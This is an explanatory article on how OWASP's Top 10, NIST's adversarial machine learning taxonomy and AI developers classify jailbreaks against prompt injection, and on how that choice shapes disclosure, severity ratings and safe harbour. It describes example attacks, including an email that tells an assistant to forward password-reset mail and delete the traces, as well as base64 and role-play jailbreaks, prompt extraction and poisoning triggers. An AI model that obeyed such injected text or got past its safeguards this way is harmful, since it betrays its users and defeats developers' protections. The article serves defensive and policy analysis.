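# How security frameworks and developer policies classify jailbreaks

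## What a jailbreak is and what its classification decides

A jailbreak is user input that gets an AI model to produce output or take an action that the developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. It is usually just typed text from someone authorized to use the system. Security bodies and AI developers disagree about what kind of problem this is. Some group jailbreaks with prompt injection, a class of attack on software built around language models. Others treat them as a problem with the model's output, separate from security, and a few have given them their own category or reporting programme. The classification determines who reads a report of a jailbreak, whether anyone has to fix the flaw by a set date, and how far the finder can count on legal protection.

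### How text reaches a model

A large language model takes in text and generates a continuation. Chatbot users see only the box they type in, but the model usually receives more text. The company that built the application writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts. It might tell the model to act as a support agent for a phone company and answer questions about bills. The user's message comes next. If the application can search the web or open files and email, it also gives the model what it retrieves.

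All of this reaches the model as a single stretch of text, the context window. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that nothing inside that window enforces a separation between instructions and data, so when two passages conflict, the model relies on patterns it learned in training. Builders intend some passages to outrank others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", assigns full trust to the platform's system prompt and high trust to the application developer's. Nothing forces the model to follow that order, though it does so more or less reliably.

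As safeguards, developers train models to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen inputs and outputs. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, notes that a harmful request then has to get past several machine learning systems instead of one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also lists access controls and offline monitoring among the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers strictly enough to block some harmless cybersecurity questions, as a margin against dangerous ones.

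Suppose a developer trains a chatbot not to swear. It declines when a user asks for a swear word, but swears when the user wraps the same request in other text that changes how the model handles it. The user has not broken into anything, since the model could already produce the word. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also uses cursing as its example of something a model can do but is trained not to do.

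A model that swears the first time anyone asks has failed without being jailbroken. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests for this difference by recording how a system responds to a plain hazardous request, the seed prompt, and then checking whether the system behaves worse after an attack technique has transformed that request. Jailbreaks also differ in reach. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out prohibited answers across many requests, while a narrow one works for only one prompt or a handful.

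### Where jailbreaks and prompt injection part

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He modelled the name on SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) illustrates prompt injection with a translation app. The app's builder writes an instruction to translate into French, and the software adds the user's text after it. If the user types an instruction to forget the translation and recite a poem like a pirate, the model may well recite the poem. This is direct injection, because the attacker types the instruction.

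In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content the model reads. Willison imagines an email assistant called Marvin. A stranger emails Marvin's owner a message telling Marvin to search the mailbox for "password reset", forward whatever it finds to the stranger, and delete the traces. The owner has only asked Marvin to summarize the day's mail.

The swearing chatbot and email assistant cases differ in who is harmed. In the chatbot case, the user gets what they wanted by bypassing the developer's safeguard, and any harm is to the developer's reputation. In the email case, an outsider manipulates the assistant into acting against its own user, who loses control of their accounts. The pirate poem falls somewhere between the two, since the user overrides the application builder but does no real damage.

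Researchers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in more than one way. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, counts an attack as an injection only if the application joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. *SoK* adopts the same test. Under it, forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. If a user disguises a request for forbidden content and the model has no system prompt, the attack is only a jailbreak, because there are no trusted instructions for the request to displace. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) instead distinguishes the two by the attacker's aim. A jailbreaker, typically the user, wants prohibited content, whereas an injection can be used to redirect the system's task, steal data or trigger unauthorised actions.

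These tests can classify the same sentence differently. Willison concedes that many chat applications put some of their safety rules in the system prompt. If the ban on swearing is there rather than in the model's training, a user who talks the chatbot out of it has committed a jailbreak, judged by aim, and a direct injection, judged by mechanism. *The Promptware Kill Chain* keeps both terms by treating them as stages. Injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context, and jailbreaking then widens what the model will do with it. Microsoft has treated each term as a category that includes the other. In a June 2024 guide, Microsoft (2024) divided jailbreaks into indirect prompt injection and a "classic" kind, in which authorised users extend their own powers over a system. Later that month, in a post on a technique named Skeleton Key, it described jailbreaks as "also known as direct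 prompt injection attacks".

### The traditional test of a vulnerability

In the traditional sense, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit against a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that nobody changes data, or the way the system works, without authority. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. The attack on the email assistant clearly exploits a vulnerability in this sense, because private messages reach a stranger and the assistant deletes mail that its owner never told it to delete.

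A jailbreak in the user's own session fits awkwardly into security classifications. A user who makes a chatbot swear sees only their own conversation, alters nobody's records and leaves the service running for everyone else. In remarks quoted in Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024), Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote that attacks like Skeleton Key narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it will do, but do not by themselves open another user's data or hand over control of the system. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* ranks indirect attacks as the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

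The three properties can be stretched to cover the case. A safeguard is part of how the system works, so defeating it could count as a loss of integrity. *The Promptware Kill Chain* takes this approach when it compares jailbreaking to privilege escalation, the step in a conventional attack where an intruder with limited access gains more. But it also says that the comparison is loose. A privilege in ordinary computing is a permission that software checks, while a jailbreak alters only the model's tendency to refuse.

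A more basic problem is that the traditional test for a vulnerability looks mainly at the system, its data and its users. If a jailbroken model helps someone build a weapon, the victims may never have touched the system. In 2024, Willison wrote that the most common risk was an embarrassing screenshot, and knew of no real crime that a jailbreak had made possible. That position is now harder to defend. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and design explosives, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Such cases make jailbreaks more dangerous but no more like a break-in, so they strengthen the argument for handling reports urgently more than the argument for calling jailbreaks vulnerabilities.

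The awkwardness also shrinks as models gain tools. Microsoft's 2024 guide treats a jailbreak as an isolated incident of limited effect if it only shows harmful text to a single user, and as more severe if it sets off automated actions or puts content in front of other people. On that view, a jailbreak's severity depends entirely on its consequences.

Jailbreaks are also harder to fix than ordinary bugs. The same input does not always produce the same output, so a reported attack may fail when a developer tries to reproduce it. Updates make any particular jailbreak less effective, but the general weakness remains. CNAS attributes this to machine learning itself, because a model only approximates the boundary between what to refuse and what to answer. Defences can still get much better. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that one of its methods had resisted universal jailbreaks through more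 than 1,700 hours of testing. In April 2026, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers overstate the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks, since some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples.

### What follows from the label

A jailbreak's classification first affects who receives the report. Software companies generally have a security team with a published address and a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how to report flaws and how the company will treat those who do. Jailbreaks that the policy excludes have to be reported elsewhere. SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, sends "model issues" to a separate safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, used that address to report a universal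 jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This single case does not show how the whole industry responds, and both Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in better channels. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, reports that developers listen but dispute severity and promise no action.

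Security teams commonly score the severity of flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide what to fix first. Developers have mostly graded jailbreaks by their own unpublished rubrics, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a top-rated finding at one company might get a very low rating at another.

The Fable 5 affair showed how serious the consequences can be when there is no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Within days of the model's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic called the finding potentially narrow and non-universal, while the administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. There was no agreed process for settling the matter. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic responded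 by withdrawing it for everyone. By the time Anthropic restored access, it had drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, as *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

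The label also affects whether someone who reports a jailbreak gets paid, because a bug bounty pays outsiders only for reports of flaws that its rules place in scope. The label may also determine whether the flaw gets a public identifier. Software vulnerabilities can receive a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which lets a vendor, a customer and a researcher be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A report handled as feedback on a model's answers ordinarily gets no such number, so outsiders have no standard way to ask whether the developer dealt with it.

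Classification also affects disclosure deadlines. Under coordinated disclosure, the custom for software flaws, a finder keeps the flaw private for a limited period, often a few months, while the vendor prepares a fix, and may then publish. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has brokered such arrangements since 1988. For jailbreaks, developers set their own timetables, and when they pay for findings, they have often required non-disclosure agreements with no end date.

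How a jailbreak is classified may also affect the legal position of the person who finds it. Disclosure policies often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Testing for jailbreaks means trying to obtain harmful output, which developers' terms of use forbid. If the security policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not cover someone who reports one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this uncertainty deters people from reporting.

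### Three recurring placements

Some schemes treat a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection, including that of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks. Microsoft did the same in its Skeleton Key post. This keeps jailbreaks classified as a security problem, but advice written for jailbreaks can fail against other prompt injections, and vice versa. Willison gives the example of a filter trained on known jailbreaks, which may catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe but let through an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, because nothing in the email looks forbidden.

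Other organisations treat jailbreaks as a content or safety issue, not a security one. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, which they reserve for matters such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. The MLCommons benchmark distinguishes the hazard, such as advice on violent crime, from the attack, the technique that produced it. Treating a jailbreak as a content or safety issue can miss the attack, because a reviewer who deals only with the offending answer leaves in place a technique that may still work on other questions.

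The remaining approach gives jailbreaks their own category. The US standards agency NIST has a class called misuse enablement, "a circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner", and Anthropic's scale comes with a separate reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Even a dedicated category must define which attacks it covers. Some people call getting a model to reveal a confidential system prompt a jailbreak. *SoK* uses it as a standard example of prompt injection, and Anthropic, which publishes Claude's system prompts itself, puts it entirely out of scope.

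## OWASP files jailbreaks under prompt injection

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications, and in 2023 it added a similar list for software built on language models, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of the newer list, under the code LLM01, and OWASP treats jailbreaking as part of that entry. Anyone who labels findings by the list therefore gives a jailbroken chatbot and a hijacked email assistant the same code.

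Practitioners write the list together. OWASP (2023) counted nearly 500 experts on the first edition, more than 125 of them active contributors, from AI and security companies, cloud and hardware suppliers, and universities. They spent a month proposing threats, wrote up 43 of them and voted in several rounds to choose ten. Smaller teams then worked on each entry and opened it to public review. OWASP (2026) says hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Sponsors include security vendors such as F5 and WitnessAI.

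The list has no legal force. OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body, and it calls the list a "standard awareness document". Auditors and corporate buyers still treat it as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for AI agents. Companies write the entry codes into security questionnaires and test suites, and Respan's product attaches an OWASP code to each flaw it confirms.

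OWASP writes mainly for people who build applications on top of models, usually models supplied by another company. These developers can write the system prompt, limit what the model can access, and filter its inputs and outputs, but they generally cannot retrain it to refuse more reliably. This helps explain many of OWASP's decisions about jailbreaks.

### The wording in three editions

OWASP's 2023 edition used "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" almost as synonyms. Its *LLM01* entry defined direct prompt injections, "also known as 'jailbreaking'", as cases in which a malicious user "overwrites or reveals the underlying system prompt". Read literally, this definition fits jailbreaks badly because it excludes persuading a model with no system prompt to explain a nerve agent. It also counts getting a support bot to recite its confidential instructions as jailbreaking, even if every safeguard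 against harmful content held.

The entry's examples also suggest that OWASP used "jailbreaking" mainly as a name for injection that the user types. One example mentions a user who obtains "private, dangerous, or otherwise undesirable information", which would cover a jailbreak. But none of the five attack scenarios ends with a user getting forbidden content. They involve a hijacked support chatbot, deleted emails, a leaked conversation, a rigged CV and a copied system prompt.

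The 2025 edition, which OWASP (2024) released on 18 November 2024, separated the terms by defining jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. SC Media, a trade publication, described jailbreaking under this definition as essentially a subset of injection, and often its most visible type. OWASP also moved leaked system prompts, the "reveals" half of the 2023 definition, to a separate entry.

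The new wording describes jailbreaks much better, but "entirely" is too strong for narrow ones. A narrow jailbreak doesn't make a model disregard its safety protocols entirely, because the model still refuses most other forbidden requests.

The current edition, published on 3 August 2026, reportedly makes jailbreaking a subset of direct prompt injection, distinguished by the attacker's goal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) paraphrases the broad general definition: prompt injection happens when input from a legitimate user or an attacker changes the model's behaviour in ways the application developer did not intend. Nearly every jailbreak of a commercial chatbot meets that definition, since few companies want their product to give out dangerous information, such as explanations of nerve agents.

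OWASP's classification fits less well when there is no application. A researcher who jailbreaks a bare model through its developer's API defeats only the model developer's intentions. Confining jailbreaks to direct injection would also exclude cases where hidden text in a web page gets a model past its refusals. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes this sequence as injection followed by jailbreaking.

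### Whether the two attacks share a cause

OWASP justifies the single entry by arguing that language models do not separate instructions from data in the text they read. For that reason, it concluded in 2023 that nothing inside the model could prevent injection completely. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. According to Respan, OWASP says in the 2026 entry that language models have no clean equivalent.

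A later paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), supports this account of injection. It found that models identify who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when a label marks its true source. The researchers measured confusion about the speaker inside the models during 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

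The same weakness may not explain jailbreaks. Suppose a model could always identify who wrote each passage and whose instructions to follow. The email assistant from the previous section would be safe, because it would treat the stranger's message as text to summarize. But if a user asked the same model for help making a chemical weapon, it would still have to either answer or refuse. If a clever rewording gets an answer, the fault lies in the model's refusal training, and better separation of instructions from data would not fix it.

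A detail in Willison's 2024 essay supports this. Meta's Llama 2 model was very resistant to harmful requests even with no system prompt. Its safeguards were in the model itself, so an attacker could defeat them without overriding anyone's written instructions.

Some jailbreaks exploit the shared weakness. A user can write text that imitates a system prompt or makes it look as if the model has already agreed to help. Perfect separation would stop both. It would also protect safety rules that an application's builder puts in the system prompt, such as the restrictions on image requests that Willison found in ChatGPT's DALL-E 3 feature. Ye and colleagues limited their study of chat jailbreaks to attacks that impersonate a more trusted speaker, and noted that jailbreaking is broader. On this evidence, the shared cause explains why jailbreaks and injections overlap, but it does not show that one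 category contains the other.

OWASP could argue more generally that prompt injection and jailbreaks are both possible because models follow learned tendencies, but that cause is too broad to justify grouping them. No enforced rule guarantees that a model will put the builder's instructions first, refuse a dangerous request, or avoid inventing a legal citation, yet OWASP lists misinformation as a separate risk.

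### Different remedies under one heading

OWASP recognizes that prompt injection and jailbreaks need different defenses. In its 2025 entry, it advised developers to build safeguards against prompt injection into system prompts and input handling, but said that preventing jailbreaks effectively requires continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Application developers can add the safeguards themselves, but they mostly depend on the company that trained the model for the updates.

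In 2023, OWASP recommended that builders give the model as few permissions as possible, have the software ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending or deleting email, and mark untrusted content as untrusted. These measures would help the owner of the email assistant, but they do little about a user who wants a dangerous recipe, because the recipe requires no permissions or outside content and the person the software would ask for approval is the attacker. Of the five measures in the entry, periodic monitoring of inputs and outputs applies best to jailbreaks, but OWASP describes it as a way to find weaknesses, not as a mitigation.

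OWASP's advice for 2026 has the same limit. "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", OWASP writes, as quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). It advises builders to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. This is sound advice for an agent that can spend money or delete files, and it limits the damage whether the agent was jailbroken or injected. When the harm lies in the answer itself, the surrounding system can only help by filtering the answer before the user sees it, and output filters are among the safeguards jailbreakers try to defeat.

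### Willison's objection and the case for one category

Willison wrote the 2024 essay because people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In addition to the test described earlier, the essay says that jailbreaks attack the safety filters built into models, whereas injections attack applications built on those models. The damage an injection can do therefore depends on what the application can access, which is why the pirate poem was harmless and the attack on the email assistant was not.

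Willison also thinks the confusion leads people to neglect prompt injection. Some users dislike safety filters, which can block an innocent question about how to "kill" processes on a server. If they believe protection against prompt injection is a kind of censorship, they dismiss it. But even someone who wants a model with no filters needs an email assistant that follows only its owner's instructions.

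Prompt injection and jailbreaks also differ in how good a defence has to be. Willison regards 99% as a failing grade in application security, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. A filter that stops 99% of attempts to make a chatbot swear is probably good enough. The difference shrinks as jailbreaks become more dangerous, since a single success could matter a great deal if the answer helps someone build a weapon.

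At least one prominent researcher has accepted the objection. Sander Schulhoff, who runs the HackAPrompt competitions in attacking models, had long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff describes dropping that view after an online discussion involving Willison and other specialists. The article appeared on 2 December 2024, two weeks after OWASP adopted the subset view in its 2025 edition. Schulhoff now attributes prompt injection mainly to model architecture, and jailbreaking to both architecture and training.

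The best argument for OWASP's classification is that one attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method of reaching it. Grouping the two suits application builders, who often cannot tell whether a hostile message got past their own system prompt, the model's training or both. Willison also notes that jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection, especially those that use AI to detect attacks. Builders therefore have reason to send reports of either kind to the same security team and to test for both.

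That is a good reason to handle the reports together, but it does not make jailbreaking a subset of injection. If jailbreaking is a goal, people can also reach it without injection. Blue41 gives the example of poisoned training data, which can plant a hidden trigger that later frees the model from its restrictions. OWASP puts that method under data and model poisoning, and in 2026 it extended that entry to cover fine-tuning, or further training, that removes a model's safety behaviour. In those cases OWASP sorts by method, so attacks with the same goal end up under different headings. NIST sorts first by goal and gives misuse its own class.

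*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, by the security company HiddenLayer, uses "prompt injection" as the broad term for manipulating a model through its prompt. The term covers both "prompt hijacking," which overrides the builder's instructions, and "jailbreaking," which attacks the safety filters. Application builders keep the single heading they find useful, and anyone choosing a remedy or counting cases can still tell the two types apart. OWASP's list has no comparable name for injections that are not jailbreaks.

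### What the 2026 incident data can show

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It could classify 6,639 of them, about 86%; the rest lacked enough detail. The votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to Respan, this weighting is meant to stop one year of imperfect data from overturning the practitioners' judgment.

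Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP calls this a defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as writing, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Misinformation received few votes but had many incidents, and rose from ninth to seventh. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more permissions or independence than its task needs, scored high on both measures and rose from sixth to third.

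Defences could plausibly explain the low number of incidents, but the counts cannot confirm this, because the number would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection or victims failed to notice it. Some injection incidents may also have been classified as excessive agency, which covers damaging actions whatever made the model misbehave. An assistant that deletes a mailbox on a stranger's orders could go under either heading. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incident record measures what has caused harm.

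Defences inside the model also appear weaker than a low count might suggest. Willison describes an October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human testers defeated all of them. If defences are keeping the count low, the reason may be less that models resist attack than that builders limit what a model can do once an attack succeeds. Such limits would not affect most jailbreaks.

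The data can show even less about jailbreaks. The ranking doesn't count them separately, so a change in the figure for prompt injection could reflect more jailbreaks, fewer hijacked assistants or neither. The databases are also likely to miss them. A vulnerability database records accepted vulnerabilities, and several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability processes. A user who wanted a forbidden answer and got it has no reason to report it, and anyone harmed later may never learn that a model was involved. A database of AI harms could include the cases that reach the news, but these are probably a small and unusual sample.

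Practitioners voted on prompt injection as a whole, so the vote does not show how much jailbreaks concern them. Prompt injection may have ranked first far more because they fear hijacked agents than because they worry about jailbroken chatbots. To find out, OWASP would have to ask voters about the two separately and classify incidents of each separately.

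## NIST files jailbreaks under misuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on AI systems first by the attacker's goal. It puts jailbreaks under misuse enablement, one of four goals. The other three correspond to the traditional security properties. OWASP instead sorts attacks first by method.

NIST's scheme is part of a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks exploiting the way AI systems learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the latest final edition, published in March 2025. Its six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government AI institutes. They wrote it for people who build, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and wanted other standards to adopt their terms. The guidance is voluntary.

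### From the attacker's goal to the technique

The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI. Attackers of either may aim for an availability breakdown, an integrity violation or a privacy compromise. Researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality". For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means circumventing the technical restrictions an owner places on a system's use. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of restrictions meant to keep a system from "producing outputs that could cause harm to others". They include safety training and system prompts among the defences an owner might apply.

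The definition lets owners decide which uses to forbid. Vassilev and colleagues argue that a taxonomy doesn't need to settle this, because the same techniques often work on different models and for different kinds of misuse. A method that makes a chatbot swear might also get it to explain how to make a weapon.

"Goal" here means what the attacker is trying to do to the system, whatever the motive. A bored teenager and a terrorist have the same goal if both are trying to get past a model's refusals.

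The next step is the capability the attack requires. For generative AI there are four:

- **Query access:** the attacker can send prompts to the model.
- **Resource control:** the attacker can change documents or web pages that the model will read.
- **Training data control:** the attacker can add or alter some of the examples the model learns from.
- **Model control:** the attacker can change the model itself, for instance through a fine-tuning service or because the developer has released its parameters.

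Each combination of goal and capability leads to one or more classes of attack, and some classes contain more specific kinds.

### A jailbreak and an injection, step by step

In the first section's example, a user gets a chatbot to swear. The user's goal is misuse, because they are getting around a restriction the developer imposed. Their capability is query access, since they only type. That makes this a direct prompting attack, NIST's term for an attack that the system's primary user makes by querying it, and specifically a jailbreak.

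The wording of the prompt matters only after that, and each of the following techniques would still be a jailbreak. The user might write the request in base64, which encodes ordinary text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Vassilev and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, because the model can read base64 but its safety training may not have covered requests written that way. The user could also ask the model to play a character who ignores all rules, which relies on competing objectives by setting the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. Attackers can also automate the search for prompts, using one model to write them and another to judge whether the answers are harmful.

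In the attack on the email assistant, the stranger wants private messages, so the goal is a privacy compromise. The stranger never uses the assistant and controls only an email that it reads, so the capability is resource control and the class is indirect prompt injection. The specific kind is "compromising connected resources". Vassilev and colleagues give almost the same example of this, an email assistant that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. When the assistant also deletes the traces, it acts against its owner's wishes, so the attack has a second goal, an integrity violation.

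The taxonomy lists some classes several times because attackers can use the same technique for different ends. The two main ways of attacking a model with text both appear under all four goals:

| Goal | The user types the attack | The attacker plants text for the model to read |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Making the system do far more computation than usual | Telling the model that it may not use its search tool |
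| Integrity | Getting an agent to run the attacker's database commands | Making the model summarize a document wrongly |
| Privacy | Extracting a confidential system prompt | Forwarding the owner's email to a stranger |
| Misuse | Jailbreaking a chatbot | Shown in the overview diagram, but without an example |

Under this arrangement, extracting a system prompt is a privacy attack because the attacker obtains information that the application's designer meant to keep hidden. Vassilev and colleagues call this prompt extraction and cite research in which a few fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A user might use very similar wording to extract a system prompt and to make a chatbot swear, but NIST would classify the two attacks differently.

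### Whether NIST makes jailbreaks a kind of prompt injection

NIST's previous edition classified jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, but the 2025 edition does not. The 2025 glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". It uses "prompt injection" only for attacks that exploit "the concatenation of untrusted input" with a prompt from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. Willison defines prompt injection in nearly the same way.

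Under these definitions, jailbreaks and direct prompt injections are overlapping types of direct prompting attack. Jailbreaking a bare model, which has no system prompt to override, involves no injection. A user who overrides a support agent's system prompt to run commands on the company's database has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, because the aim is to tamper with the system rather than to obtain forbidden output. Persuading a chatbot to ignore a ban in its system prompt is both. Some direct attacks are neither, such as giving a model the start of a memorized passage so that it continues with someone's phone number.

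The previous edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, labelled 2023 but published in January 2024) had no such overlap. It defined direct prompt injection as a user injecting text to change a language model's behaviour, which covers almost any jailbreak. It treated a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection carried out to abuse the model, and its glossary entry describes an attack that "employs prompt injection". Jailbreaks are therefore a subclass of direct prompt injection in that edition.

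Some of the older usage survives in the 2025 edition. The only index entry under misuse is "Prompt Injection", with the identifier NISTAML.018. The section on direct prompting attacks has the same identifier, even though it describes direct prompt injection as only a subset of them. The advice on defences then uses "direct prompt injection" for the whole class. NIST acknowledged an error in the index in June 2025, but on a different page from the misuse entry. Two of the authors, Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, also used the term loosely on the Cisco blog, describing direct prompt injection as a way to create malicious content.

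The glossary is the better guide to what NIST means, since it defines the terms and the main discussion of direct prompting attacks agrees with it. Still, the index causes a problem for anyone who uses its identifiers to record incidents. Jailbreaks have no identifier of their own, and NISTAML.018 appears under all four goals, so someone who sees only that number in a log can't tell a jailbreak from an attack on an agent's database. The log would also need to include NISTAML.04, the identifier for misuse.

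### From abuse to misuse

The fourth goal also changed between editions. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues called it "abuse violations" and applied it when an attacker repurposed a generative AI system for their own ends, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. The definition did not require the attacker to get around any restriction, so using an unrestricted model to write malware would have qualified.

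The abuse category also included many attacks on a system's users. The 2024 edition listed phishing and the spread of malware through indirect injection, along with an experiment in which researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The 2025 edition moved misleading answers and links to malicious sites into its discussion of integrity. It also made circumventing a safeguard part of the definition of misuse, so the category now fits jailbreaks much more closely.

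NIST gave only a general reason for the revision, saying that it restructured the material on generative AI to reflect recent developments and the ways businesses were using the technology. The 2025 introduction explains that developers had been adding technical protections against harmful uses, which gave attackers something new to attack. This accounts for the emphasis on circumvention, but the authors don't explain why they stopped defining jailbreaks as prompt injections. New contributors may have influenced the change. Xander Davies and Maia Hamin joined from the British and American government institutes, and the British institute tests developers' safeguards against jailbreaks.

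NIST planned to update the 2025 edition every year, but the next version took about 20 months. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title that focuses on attacks against agents and adds a separate index for them. It also replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The draft still organizes attacks partly by goals and capabilities. It is open for comment until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

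### What a separate goal achieves

Because NIST treats misuse as a separate attacker goal, it can classify the swearing chatbot as the result of an attack without first deciding whether a safeguard is part of the system's integrity. Misuse also covers harm to outsiders, because the restrictions in its definition include those meant to protect others. The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it leaves out a model that swears the first time someone asks.

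Sorting by goal also groups attacks that OWASP separates. Attackers can enable misuse through typed jailbreaks, triggers planted in training data, or fine-tuning circumvention, NIST's term for further training that removes a model's refusals. The capability step shows how these attacks differ, which matters to defenders because a filter on users' prompts does nothing against someone who has downloaded and retrained the model.

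The boundary between misuse and integrity is less clear. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. Every jailbreak also meets that definition if the developer intended the model to refuse. In most of their examples, an integrity attack turns the system against its own users or owner, whereas misuse uses its abilities for a purpose the owner has forbidden. But they never make this distinction a rule, and an attack involving an agent can fit both categories. A user who persuades a coding agent to attack another company's server has defeated its refusals and also manipulated its use of tools. Listing both goals would describe the attack well, but two people counting incidents could easily classify it differently.

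NIST also uses "jailbreak" inconsistently. The section on indirect prompt injection lists jailbreaking as a technique for violating integrity, in which planted text replaces the system prompt with the attacker's instructions. But the glossary limits the term to attacks by the system's primary user. If hidden text on a web page gets past a model's refusals, the attack is therefore an indirect injection under the glossary, but also a jailbreak under the section on indirect attacks.

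Misuse could also cover more than NIST probably intended. NIST counts system prompts as technical restrictions, and its definition mentions harm to others only as an example. A user who gets Willison's translation app to produce a pirate poem has arguably bypassed the owner's restrictions on its use. The definition has no minimum level of harm, so it could include this case, though few people would call it an attack worth recording.

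### Severity and the duty to fix

NIST's scheme provides no way to rank jailbreaks. A jailbreak that produces a swear word and one that produces instructions for a nerve agent have the same goal, capability, class and kind. Vassilev and colleagues discuss features that would help with a ranking, such as whether an attack is universal and whether it transfers to other models, but they don't turn these into a scale. They also don't recommend how much risk to accept, because they say this depends too heavily on the application.

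They don't assign responsibility for repairs either. Their suggested defences cover every stage of a model's development and use, from safety training and bug bounties to filters and bans for malicious users. Different companies may control these stages, since one often trains the model and another builds the application. Some measures involve neither company. For instance, organizations that fear AI-assisted hacking could use AI to find flaws in their own software first.

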